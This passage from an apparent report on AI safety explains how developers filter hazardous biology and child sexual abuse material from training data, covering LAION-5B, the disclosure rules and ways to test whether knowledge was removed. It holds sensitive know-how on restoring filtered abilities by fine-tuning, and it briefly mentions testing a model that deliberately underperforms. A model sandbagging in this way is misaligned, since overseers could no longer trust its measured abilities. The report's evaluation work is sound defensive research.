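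*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the system would have worked early in that pandemic. The exemption is difficult to apply in this case because scientists may need the data to find out whether an outbreak is significant. The board would need the power to release data on a new pathogen within hours, before anyone could be sure how serious it was.

Developers can also control access to the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grouping tools by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users, and verifying that users meet them. Managed access protects better than a filter that an attacker can easily undo, but it requires keeping the weights of the riskiest tools private.

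### What to combine with a filter

A filter's value depends mainly on who controls the weights and how easily an attacker could replace the missing knowledge. The last column lists the minimum safeguards to use alongside a filter, and these may not be enough for the open releases.

| Type of release | Hazard | What filtering adds | What must stand beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model for the public | Chemical or biological weapons knowledge | A backup if screening fails or someone steals the weights | Screening of requests and answers, monitoring of tool use, protection of the weights |
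| Closed model in two versions | The same | A less hazardous version for most users | Vetting, logs and stronger security for the specialist version; a quick route for urgent medical questions |
| Open-weight language model | The same | A higher cost of misuse, including after refusals are gone | Tests after fine-tuning and with documents supplied; further tamper resistance; a decision to withhold the weights if the tests go badly |
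| Open-weight language model | Cyberattacks | A partial reduction, since programming skill remains | The same tests, with tools and ample computation |
| Open biological sequence model | Help with designing dangerous viruses | Selective but cheaply reversible loss of ability | Controls on new high-risk data; managed access instead of open weights for the riskiest models |

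## Removing child sexual abuse material from training data

A developer must remove CSAM from its training data, whereas it can reasonably decide to keep virology papers. It has to find a few illegal images among billions of lawful ones, preferably without any employee seeing the illegal ones.

### From choosing sources to keeping records

The fullest public description of how to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from training data is Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the charity wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and seven companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI. The work starts with choosing sources, and a developer should leave out websites that specialists know to carry CSAM. Interpol and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, offer resources for blocking such sites.

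The developer then compares each remaining file with databases of known CSAM, runs a classifier to look for material that is not in the databases, and removes what it finds before preparing the data for training. Thorn recommends doing the same, where possible, with data the developer already holds. If the material came from somebody else's dataset, the developer should also tell the dataset's maintainers, since others will have downloaded the same files.

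The next step is to file a report, which in the United States goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the operator of the national CyberTipline. Federal law requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report apparent CSAM once they know of it and to preserve what they report, but it does not require them to search for it. Some AI developers fall outside these categories, and Thorn advises every developer to ask a lawyer which rules apply. A company with a duty to preserve a file must remove it from the training data and store it securely instead of deleting it.

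Thorn also asks developers to write these procedures down and train staff to follow them. A useful log would include the web address behind each match, the date of collection, the tool and its settings, the database version, and the report sent to the authorities. Investigators may be unable to trace the source without the address, and nobody can tell later which files the developer could have recognised at the time unless the log includes the database version.

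Staff need protection because exposure to this material can cause lasting trauma. Where possible, engineers should handle only codes and scores and leave confirmation to specialists with legal permission to view the images.

Developers of text-only models also need to do some of this filtering. Thorn uses the broader term "child sexual exploitation material", which includes grooming messages and advertisements for CSAM. Image matching cannot find this text, so developers need text classifiers that work in every language in the dataset.

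### How matching works

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Child-protection organisations can share lists of hashes of illegal images without sharing the images, and a developer can check its own files against these lists without anyone having to view the files.

An exact hash, such as MD5, depends on every bit of the file. Identical copies have the same hash, but saving a picture again at slightly lower quality produces a completely different one. Different files almost never share a hash by accident, and a computer can check billions of hashes quickly.

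A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. In a simple version, a program shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and makes 64 comparisons between neighbouring squares, recording 1 if the first is lighter and 0 if it is not. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions d at which their codes differ, and reports a match if

d ≤ t,

where t is a threshold that somebody has to choose. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three positions, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known tool of this kind, uses a more elaborate calculation for the same purpose.

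A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent images. Suppose a dataset has 5.85 billion images, of which 1,008 are known CSAM, and the tool wrongly matches one innocent image in a million. It would produce about 5,850 false matches, so even if it found every known illegal image, only about 15 per cent of its matches would be correct. The developer can spare a few thousand images, but the false matches are a bigger problem for the people who receive the reports.

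Both kinds of hash can find only files that someone has already discovered, classified and added to a database, so they miss new photographs of abuse and most newly generated images. Finding these requires a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM, which estimates the probability that each image is CSAM. Few organisations are allowed to hold the material needed to train one, and *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that no standard evaluation datasets exist. A developer that buys a classifier therefore has to rely largely on the supplier's figures for recall. It should ask for those figures broken down by skin colour, because Thorn warns that automated tools may recognise abuse of light-skinned children more often than abuse of dark-skinned children.

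| Tool | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical copies of listed files | Altered copies and unlisted files |
| Perceptual hash | Listed files, including resized or re-saved copies | Unlisted files and heavily altered copies |
| CSAM classifier | Possible new material | An unknown share, since developers cannot easily test it |
| Search for similar images | Files related to a confirmed one in the same dataset | Files unlike any confirmed one |
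| Adult-content filter | CSAM that resembles adult pornography | Exploitation without nudity, and other material unlike commercial pornography |

The adult-content filters that many developers already have can miss signals specific to CSAM, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year of its work with AI companies. Offenders often produce the material cheaply and try to hide where they made it, so it can look quite different from the adult images used to train these filters. Some exploitative pictures of children contain no nudity. Thorn supplies specialised detection software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is convincing. An adult-content filter is useful in addition to hash matching but is a poor substitute for it.

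### LAION-5B

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. It contained 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions, but not the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it downloaded them from those links. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, trained their models on parts of the dataset.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported finding many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology. His team was not allowed to look at the illegal images it was searching for.

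Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team began with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. It sent the images' web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched and checked the images, so Stanford never downloaded them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may lawfully view such material, then examined the matches and removed false ones.

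The researchers used the confirmed images to find others by searching for entries with similar content, using the mathematical description of each image that LAION had published. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA. They ran Thorn's classifier on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise and passed the highest-scoring ones to C3P. They also compared exact hashes in the dataset's files with hashes from NCMEC.

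The PhotoDNA service allowed five queries a second by default. Checking the whole dataset at that speed would have taken about 37 years, so the team started with the images most likely to be abuse material. The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The validated images made up about one in 5.8 million entries, so a random sample of a million entries would have had only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them. Spot checks therefore cannot show that a dataset is free of CSAM, though they may be useful for judging text quality.

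Thiel considered his count a significant underestimate. About 30 per cent of the links his team checked no longer worked, and the hash databases were incomplete. He told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what he had found, though he called this a gut feeling.

Before releasing the dataset, LAION had tried to filter it using a model that compares images with words and a list of keywords for things it wanted to exclude. But some of the keywords were legal terms, which such a model is unlikely to connect with anything visible. Thiel thought that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed all the known material while assembling the dataset.

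In August 2022, a user had already reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted copies of the dataset. One of the engineers behind LAION-5B replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry because of its caption. LAION (2024) says it learned of Thiel's findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. During both delays, other people could still download the images, so anyone who publishes a dataset should provide a reporting channel, and anyone who finds CSAM in one should report it there immediately.

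### The cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had calculated exact hashes of the images in early 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare them with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P, and 3,114 from Thiel, without visiting any links. It removed 2,236 links.

LAION's count of 2,236 links does not refute claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to CSAM, although LAION says it does. LAION describes the count as an upper limit on the links to CSAM known to its partners. The charities' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 links matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Many of these were probably altered copies, which PhotoDNA can recognise and exact hashes cannot, although some may have been suspected images that nobody had confirmed. In either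 case, the 16.2 million exact hashes missed about half of the links LAION decided to remove, and they could not have found any material that was new to the charities.

LAION also argues that many of the 2,236 links are probably dead. If so, someone who downloads the dataset today would get fewer images from those links. This is less relevant to models that companies trained in 2022, when more of the links worked.

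If LAION had published a corrected dataset with only the suspected links removed, anyone could have compared it with the old version to get a list of those links. LAION therefore also removed images that its classifier rated as almost certainly explicit and whose text contained suspicious keywords. In total, it removed about 65 million entries, of which roughly one in 29,000 was suspected CSAM. A second version, "research-safe", leaves out about 176 million entries to try to exclude most adult content.

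LAION's adult-content classifier had given most of the suspected images a score above 0.95, but this may overstate how much CSAM such a filter would catch. Thiel's team began its search with the images that the classifier rated highest, so it was much more likely to find CSAM that the classifier recognised. Even so, Thiel sent LAION the hashes of 92 samples with scores below 0.95, and nobody knows how many others the classifier missed.

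Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But cleaning the dataset did not change the models people had already trained on it. In 2023, Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and he thought most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset.

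### NudeNet and Amazon

CSAM can also contaminate the data that researchers use to build safety tools. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images in NudeNet that were known or suspected to be abuse, exploitation or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed victims whom authorities had already identified.

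This is about one image in 1,000, thousands of times the rate of validated CSAM in LAION-5B. The two figures cover different categories of material, but the difference is not surprising, because NudeNet's creator collected some of its images from adult websites. The charity looked only for abuse images it already knew about, so the true number may be higher.

The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. Canadian Centre for Child Protection staff found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. They examined 50 of them and found that 13 used the dataset and 29 relied on the classifier. A developer should therefore check the datasets behind its filters as carefully as the data for its main model. Researchers who use only the classifier do not hold the images, but they still benefit from a collection that contained them.

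Amazon's reports are harder to interpret. In a letter to U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in 2025 while scanning public web data for its AI models, removed all of them before training, and reported them to NCMEC. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, called the volume "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

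Amazon said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The figure therefore does not mean that Amazon found a million illegal images. Exact hash matching needs no threshold, so Amazon was presumably using perceptual matching with a loose setting.

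The figure also doesn't measure how much CSAM people make with AI. During 2025, newspapers reported a steep rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC, which many readers took to mean a rise in AI-generated abuse images. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society later explained that all of Amazon's hundreds of thousands of reports were matches to known CSAM in training data. NCMEC needs a separate category for such reports, because otherwise one company's data cleaning can hide the trend NCMEC is trying to measure.

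NCMEC called Amazon's reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, and Amazon said it could not give further details about where the material came from. A developer that scans a web crawl should keep each file's address until it has finished reporting. Otherwise it may remove the material from its own dataset while the original stays online.

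Amazon may have filed more reports than its competitors because it collected worse data, scanned more thoroughly or set a looser threshold for flagging material, so the high number doesn't show that it was more careless. If customers and regulators treat a large number of reports as a scandal, other companies will have a reason to search less.

### Why clean data does not prevent generation

An image generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen such a picture, because it has learned about astronauts and horses separately. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. It means that a model trained on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children can produce abusive images even if its training data contained no CSAM.

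Apart from the legal duty, removing CSAM is still worthwhile because it may affect the model's behaviour. An image generator can memorise pictures that appear many times in its training data, and Thiel was particularly concerned that repeated abuse images would reinforce the likeness of specific victims. He thought CSAM in the dataset probably influenced the models' output, but could not say how much it added to what they could already produce by combining concepts.

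Thorn advises developers of open models to avoid training an image, video or audio generator on both depictions of children and adult sexual content, to make it harder for the model to combine the two into abuse material. For most companies, excluding the adult content is the better choice, because few businesses need to generate pornography, and a generator that cannot draw children cannot illustrate a family story or a school textbook.

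Excluding adult content also seems technically easier. Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, told Thorn that its software for detecting sexual content was about 95 per cent accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally performed worse. Teenagers and young adults can look alike, so a filter based on apparent age would make many of its most serious mistakes in telling them apart.

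The effect of an imperfect separation is uncertain. Thorn cites *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a 2023 study by Maya Okawa and colleagues that used artificial data. Suppose a model draws each of two harmless concepts correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its success rate at combining them is the product of the two rates, or 81 per cent. If filtering reduces one of the rates to 10 per cent, the success rate for the combination falls to 9 per cent. Under these simple assumptions, removing one concept achieves most of the benefit, but a model that retains some ability to draw both will still sometimes combine them.

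Kale and colleagues also cite research showing that text-to-image models need a critical number of examples before they can combine concepts. An imperfect filter could therefore work if it left fewer examples than that. But web datasets are so large that even a good filter leaves many behind. If the 176 million entries missing from LAION's "research-safe" version were all explicit and made up 95 per cent of the explicit images, more than 9 million explicit images would remain. Nobody has established whether this exceeds the critical number for a large generator.

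Kale and colleagues list the effect of partial cleaning first among 15 open research problems in child safety. Studies of language models and image generators show that filtering can reduce harmful abilities, but they do not provide the strong guarantee that this harm calls for. The paper suggests studying the question with two harmless concepts as stand-ins. Researchers could remove varying amounts of one from the training data and measure when the model stops combining them. This would show how the effect of cleaning changes with the filter's recall, though the result might not transfer exactly to the real case.

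The second problem on the list is how to block a dangerous combination while leaving both concepts in the model. A developer could keep sensitive material in a separate store that it can disconnect, like the removable modules for hazardous knowledge described earlier. The developer would still have to decide which images belong in the store, and would still misclassify some. The model might also get worse at drawing harmless subjects.

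Further training is a more serious obstacle for open-weight models. An attacker has to find good material to restore filtered weapons knowledge, but offenders who misuse image generators often already have CSAM. Kale and colleagues report that some use it to fine-tune open models on their own computers. Clean pretraining data does little to stop them. Researchers have proposed models that deteriorate when someone fine-tunes them for a forbidden purpose, but developing this defence usually requires training on the forbidden task, which would be illegal for CSAM.

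A developer that discovers CSAM in its training data after training a model has no good, inexpensive remedy either. Unlearning cannot guarantee that the illegal images no longer influence the model, and users can sometimes get around it with unusual prompts. Retraining from scratch without the images would remove their influence, but Kale and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive.

### Why developers cannot simply test the model

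U.S. federal law prohibits creating or attempting to create CSAM, even to test a safety system, as Meta told Thorn. Kale and colleagues write that current techniques for extracting training images from a model raise the same legal problem, because they rely on prompting the model to produce those images.

Thorn suggests testing the relevant abilities separately. The developer checks whether the model can produce adult sexual content, including content that depicts a specific person, and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. The developer also considers how well the model combines concepts in general, which could be measured with harmless pairs of concepts. If the model does well on all three, the developer should assume that people can misuse it to make CSAM.

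Like a test of proxy knowledge about weapons, this test is most informative when the model fails it. A generator that cannot draw explicit adult images is unlikely to produce CSAM as released, but this result gives little evidence about what the model could do after fine-tuning. A model that can draw both kinds of content separately might also be poor at combining them. Thorn calls the method one option and notes that researchers are still studying how the separate abilities relate to the dangerous one.

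Companies with closed models can also test the safeguards around the model. Google reports more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for child-safety testing across text, images, video and audio, and says that, as far as the law allowed, it evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. After taking legal advice, a developer could reduce the legal risk further by testing its prompt filter with the image generator disconnected. This would show whether the filter catches a request, but not what the model would generate if the filter failed.

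Existing legal exceptions mostly concern real abuse images. 404 Media reported in 2023 that Canadian law made some allowance for research, and that an agreement with British prosecutors allowed the IWF to download, view and hold CSAM for its work. Two researchers at Purdue University in the United States had law-enforcement status and worked in a secure police facility. These arrangements help specialists check a suspicious dataset, but as described they do not permit an AI company to generate new images.

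Thorn wants governments and companies to set up partnerships that allow lawful, safe testing. These partnerships would have to specify who may test, where, and what happens to any images the model produces. They should also require developers to act on the results, since permission to test has little value if a company can release the model regardless of the results.

### The pledges and the first progress report

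In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced a set of child-safety principles for generative AI. Companies that have now committed to them include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promise to avoid sources with a known risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), to detect and remove it from training data, and to report confirmed cases. They also promise to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data and to test their models within the law, but there is no penalty for breaking these pledges.

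*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual progress report, describes what most of these companies did between April 2024 and April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, refer to their existing public reports, or do both. Some gave far more detail about their training data than others.

| Company | What it reported about its training data | Weakness of the account |
|---|---|---|
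| Anthropic | It was setting up hash matching and had begun using a general adult-content filter on crawled images | Hash matching was not yet in place |
| Google | It uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers, and found and reported some CSAM in 2025 | No number of files |
| Meta | It filters every dataset, except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with standard protections | The exempt platforms may still carry CSAM |
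| Metaphysic | Staff review every item from film studios, and software separates sexual content from depictions of children | Weaker tools for estimating age |
| Mistral AI | Its own classifiers remove all nudity, and it avoids certain websites | No performance figures |
| OpenAI | It takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content | No description of the method |

One criterion for Meta's exemption is whether a platform says publicly that it looks for and removes CSAM. Yet the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that some of the known CSAM in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media. Hash matching adds little to the expense of training a model, so a developer has little reason to skip it because a platform has promised to remove CSAM itself.

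Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100 per cent of its datasets for CSAM and other exploitation material, but Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this refers to its adult-content filter. The percentage alone could easily lead readers to think that the company had checked everything with specialised tools. It would be better to report the tool, the hash database and the share of files checked with each.

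Thorn lists the filtering of "multiple training datasets" as a first-year success. It also says that more companies need a plan for the combination problem, and that companies releasing open-weight models should clean their data as carefully as they do for closed ones. The criticism is plausible, but the published answers vary too much in detail to rank the companies. OpenAI, for example, gives only one sentence on data cleaning, which is too little to judge the quality of its system.

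The report relies almost entirely on what the companies chose to disclose, and Thorn states that it did not confirm, investigate or audit this information. Thorn assessed the gap between a company's promises and its actions only if the company agreed. The entries on training data for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contain no such assessment. The report has no entry on training data for Amazon and links instead to Amazon's own transparency report.

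## What outsiders can check from published documents and the finished model

Outsiders can read what an AI company publishes and test the models it releases. The documents usually show that the company filtered its training data, but not how well. Testers who have the weights can measure a model's knowledge, but they cannot easily tell whether filtering explains the results. For CSAM, outsiders depend on the documents because they can learn almost nothing about the dataset by testing the model.

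### What developers disclose about their filters

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about filtering harmful content from pretraining data. No developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used, or how it had evaluated the result.

OpenAI reports that it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data for its gpt-oss models by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Readers cannot tell from these statements how many documents the filters removed or how many hazardous ones they missed.

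Halving a dataset may also remove less knowledge than it seems to. If a developer drops half the documents at random, a fact that appears in k of them survives with probability

1 − 0.5^k.

A fact found in one document has an even chance of surviving the filter, but a fact found in five has a 97 per cent chance. The second fact will appear less often in the training data, which may weaken what the model learns, but it will probably still appear.

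| Models | What the developer removed | Method | Share removed | Test of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, by OpenAI | Harmful text, especially on biosecurity | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Not given, apart from the halved biology datasets | Not given |
| Experimental models, by Anthropic | CBRN text | Classifier, described in outline | Not given | WMDP questions, compared with unfiltered models |
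| Research models, by O'Brien and colleagues | Biothreat proxy knowledge | Blocklist and classifier, with public code | 8.42% of pretraining documents | WMDP-Bio and several attacks, compared with an unfiltered model |

The two fuller accounts describe experiments rather than products. Among commercial models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model with reduced hacking ability, is a partial exception because the company published a score for a similar version without the safeguards.

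Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google described the training data of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 very briefly in the documents released with the models, much as they had for earlier versions.

A company that needs to keep its detailed criteria secret could still publish the share of text it removed at each training stage, the filter's precision and estimated recall, and test scores with and without the filter. An attacker couldn't use these numbers to work out which papers to look for.

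Outsiders have even less information for checking capability estimates. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 were well documented but did not cover dangerous capabilities. Without a published forecast, a developer can claim after testing the model that it expected the results. If a published forecast named the test and the set-up, anyone with suitable access could easily check it by running the same test on the finished model.

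### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty also applies to free and open-source models, and the summary must cover data from every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training.

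Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. If they collected web pages themselves, they must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. This could show that a developer had copied a large archive of scientific papers. It is less likely to reveal a source of CSAM, because a small website might not be on the list.

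The template's section on removing illegal content mentions CSAM and terrorist material and gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of suitable measures. But it calls for only a "general description", so a company whose tools catch half of the known abuse images in its data could truthfully write the same thing as one whose tools catch nearly all of them.

The template requires even less disclosure about weapons-related text. Most of this text is lawful, and the section on illegal content excludes ordinary choices about which data to use. A developer could use an optional box to report that it removed thousands of virology papers, but it would not have to disclose whether it removed any.

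Outsiders also cannot estimate a model's capabilities well from the summary. An estimate based on training computation requires the number of training tokens, but the template offers only three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Even if the number of parameters were public, two models with the same number could both fall in that range and differ 10,000-fold in computation.

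### The summaries companies have published

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and a colleague at Mozilla developed 242 checks for grading public summaries of training content. In January 2026, they could find only four summaries and one similar document (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). None of the four came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

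On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August, the Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

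By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 models, including gpt-oss, that appeared to need a summary but lacked one. The lab gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+ for transparency on every model of theirs it had graded. The French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the Apertus models, were among those it graded highest.

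These grades are weak evidence about filtering. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing, and that part of the template covers copyright as well as illegal content. Apertus scored 100 per cent on that part in January, which means its developers answered the questions well. The template has no question about the filter's recall, so a developer with a poor filter can still get a good grade.

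The wording of a summary can still reveal gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) objects to Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, because this leaves open whether it used them for the model in question. It also reports that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing CSAM. The omission does not prove that xAI skipped the work, but it gives a regulator a clear reason to ask whether xAI did it.

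When the lab wrote this in August, no company had complied with the request for domain names. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which dated version they had used. A researcher who knew the version could at least examine the raw pages a developer had started from. The AI Office has little reason to pursue this for the sake of filtering, because the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a model's training data contained particular content.

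### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required a similar document since 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to the public in the state, with narrow exceptions such as systems made only for national security. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the amended text, which lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the training data.

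The list's item on filtering requires the developer to disclose whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. "Yes, to remove low-quality and harmful text" would probably be enough. The developer does not have to say which subjects it removed, how it removed them or how well the removal worked, and the list does not mention CSAM or weapons.

The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that California's AB 2013 sets no specific penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their documents by the deadline, while xAI sued, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's version as a short summary touching on each of the twelve items and Anthropic's as more structured.

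Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 would reveal a weak filter. At most, a false or missing statement would give authorities a reason to investigate. The California list includes the developer's data collection period, which helps with one of the tests below.

### Absent, suppressed or badly elicited

If a model without a search tool answers questions about hazardous biology correctly more often than chance would explain, it has the knowledge. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, later training may have suppressed it without removing it, or a better prompt might elicit it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model.

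A low score also has a margin of error, which is about three percentage points either way for a score of 25 per cent on 868 four-option questions. The model could therefore have learned the answers to about 4 per cent of the questions and still score no better than chance.

A tester with the weights can separate the three explanations by running these tests in order:

1. Ask plain questions, then ask them in other formats and with worked examples in the prompt. Use the base model if the developer has published it, because it has had no refusal training.
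2. Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. This shows whether the model can understand the subject and is willing to answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on unrelated text and ask the original questions again. This text cannot teach the model the missing biology, so a large rise means that the knowledge was already there.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy on half of the hazard-related questions, with their answers, and test it on the other half. The tester must choose facts that a model cannot work out from one another.
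5. Fine-tune another copy on all the relevant text and measure how much it needs to catch up with a comparable unfiltered model.

The scores below are invented for a four-option test. They show the pattern to expect for each explanation.

| Test | Badly elicited | Suppressed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Other formats and worked examples | 50% | 29% | 27% |
| Passage supplied | 75% | 32% | 72% |
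| After unrelated fine-tuning | 40% | 47% | 26% |
| Held-out half, after training on the other half | 52% | 50% | 28% |

The small rise to 28 per cent in the last column could come from practice with the question format. O'Brien and colleagues saw a rise of about two points from such practice alone. A tester can check for this by fine-tuning another copy of the model on questions about an unrelated subject. Training on half the questions also helps when testing a model that deliberately underperforms, because the training rewards correct answers.

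In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, models treated with circuit breaking showed the "suppressed" pattern in the third and fourth rows, and filtered models showed the "absent" one. But a developer may use both methods, and the resulting model would look suppressed when given the passage but would not recover after unrelated fine-tuning. A tester who stopped early would therefore misjudge it.

Tests that alter a model's internal activity can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues altered this activity while the model processed a prompt, choosing alterations that made it answer 32 other questions correctly. The method was surprisingly effective at raising filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models rated each answer separately. They suspect that it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A tester who used only that format could have wrongly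 concluded that the models still contained the biology knowledge.

Probing has a similar weakness. In a linear probe, the tester fits a simple formula that predicts some property from the numbers inside the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applied one to Evo 2, the genome model trained without certain viruses. With no fine-tuning of the model, the probe predicted virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes) and the effects of mutations about as well as a probe of a model trained on unfiltered data. This is good evidence that an attacker could get useful predictions with little effort, but weaker evidence that Evo 2 already contained the knowledge, because the tester supplies labelled examples when fitting the probe.

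### Testing gpt-oss by further training

For an open-weight model, the last test in the sequence is closest to what an attacker would do. OpenAI ran a version of this test before releasing gpt-oss, using its own advanced training methods to fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous biology and cyber tasks. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field.

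OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. One of these concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected one. METR also wanted the training data to resemble the test more closely, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols into which its o3 model had deliberately inserted errors.

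Both changes matter because a flawed test or unsuitable training data can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. METR's review covered the method. Because the weights are public, outsiders can also run their own attacks and compare the results with OpenAI's.

Passing such a test doesn't show that the filter worked. A model could stay below "High" because its developer removed the right documents, or because it was never capable enough to reach it. OpenAI's result is compatible with the finding, mentioned earlier, that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss.

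To show that filtering caused a gap in a model's knowledge, a tester needs the same model trained on unfiltered data, which usually only the developer could make. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own filtered and unfiltered protein models, but nobody outside a large company can do that for a frontier model. A rougher method is to compare the model with others of similar general ability. Suppose it scores 70 per cent on ordinary biology, where its peers average 71, but 35 per cent on virology, where they average 60. It trails by one point in biology and 25 in virology, and the 24-point difference suggests that the developer did something specific to virology. The fine-tuning tests can help show whether the developer removed the knowledge or suppressed it.

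### Asking whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular document. Models usually predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they have not seen. Some documents are easier to predict than others, so the tester compares the model with a reference model that did not train on the document:

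membership score = reference model's loss on the document − tested model's loss on it.

A high score suggests that the tested model was trained on the document. But a large language model may be trained on a document only once, among hundreds of millions of others, so scores for training documents can be barely higher than scores for other documents. Suppose the average difference is 0.1 standard deviations. A tester given one document of each kind would then correctly pick the training document about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

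Groups of documents are easier to judge than single documents. With 1,000 suspected documents and 1,000 comparison documents, the same average difference would be about 2.2 times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that the developer trained on at least some of the suspected ones. But the two groups have to be alike in every other way, which is hard to arrange. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so a tester could use later papers as the comparison group, since the models cannot have been trained on them. However, later papers also discuss newer subjects, which could make them harder to predict whether or not the suspected papers were in the training data.

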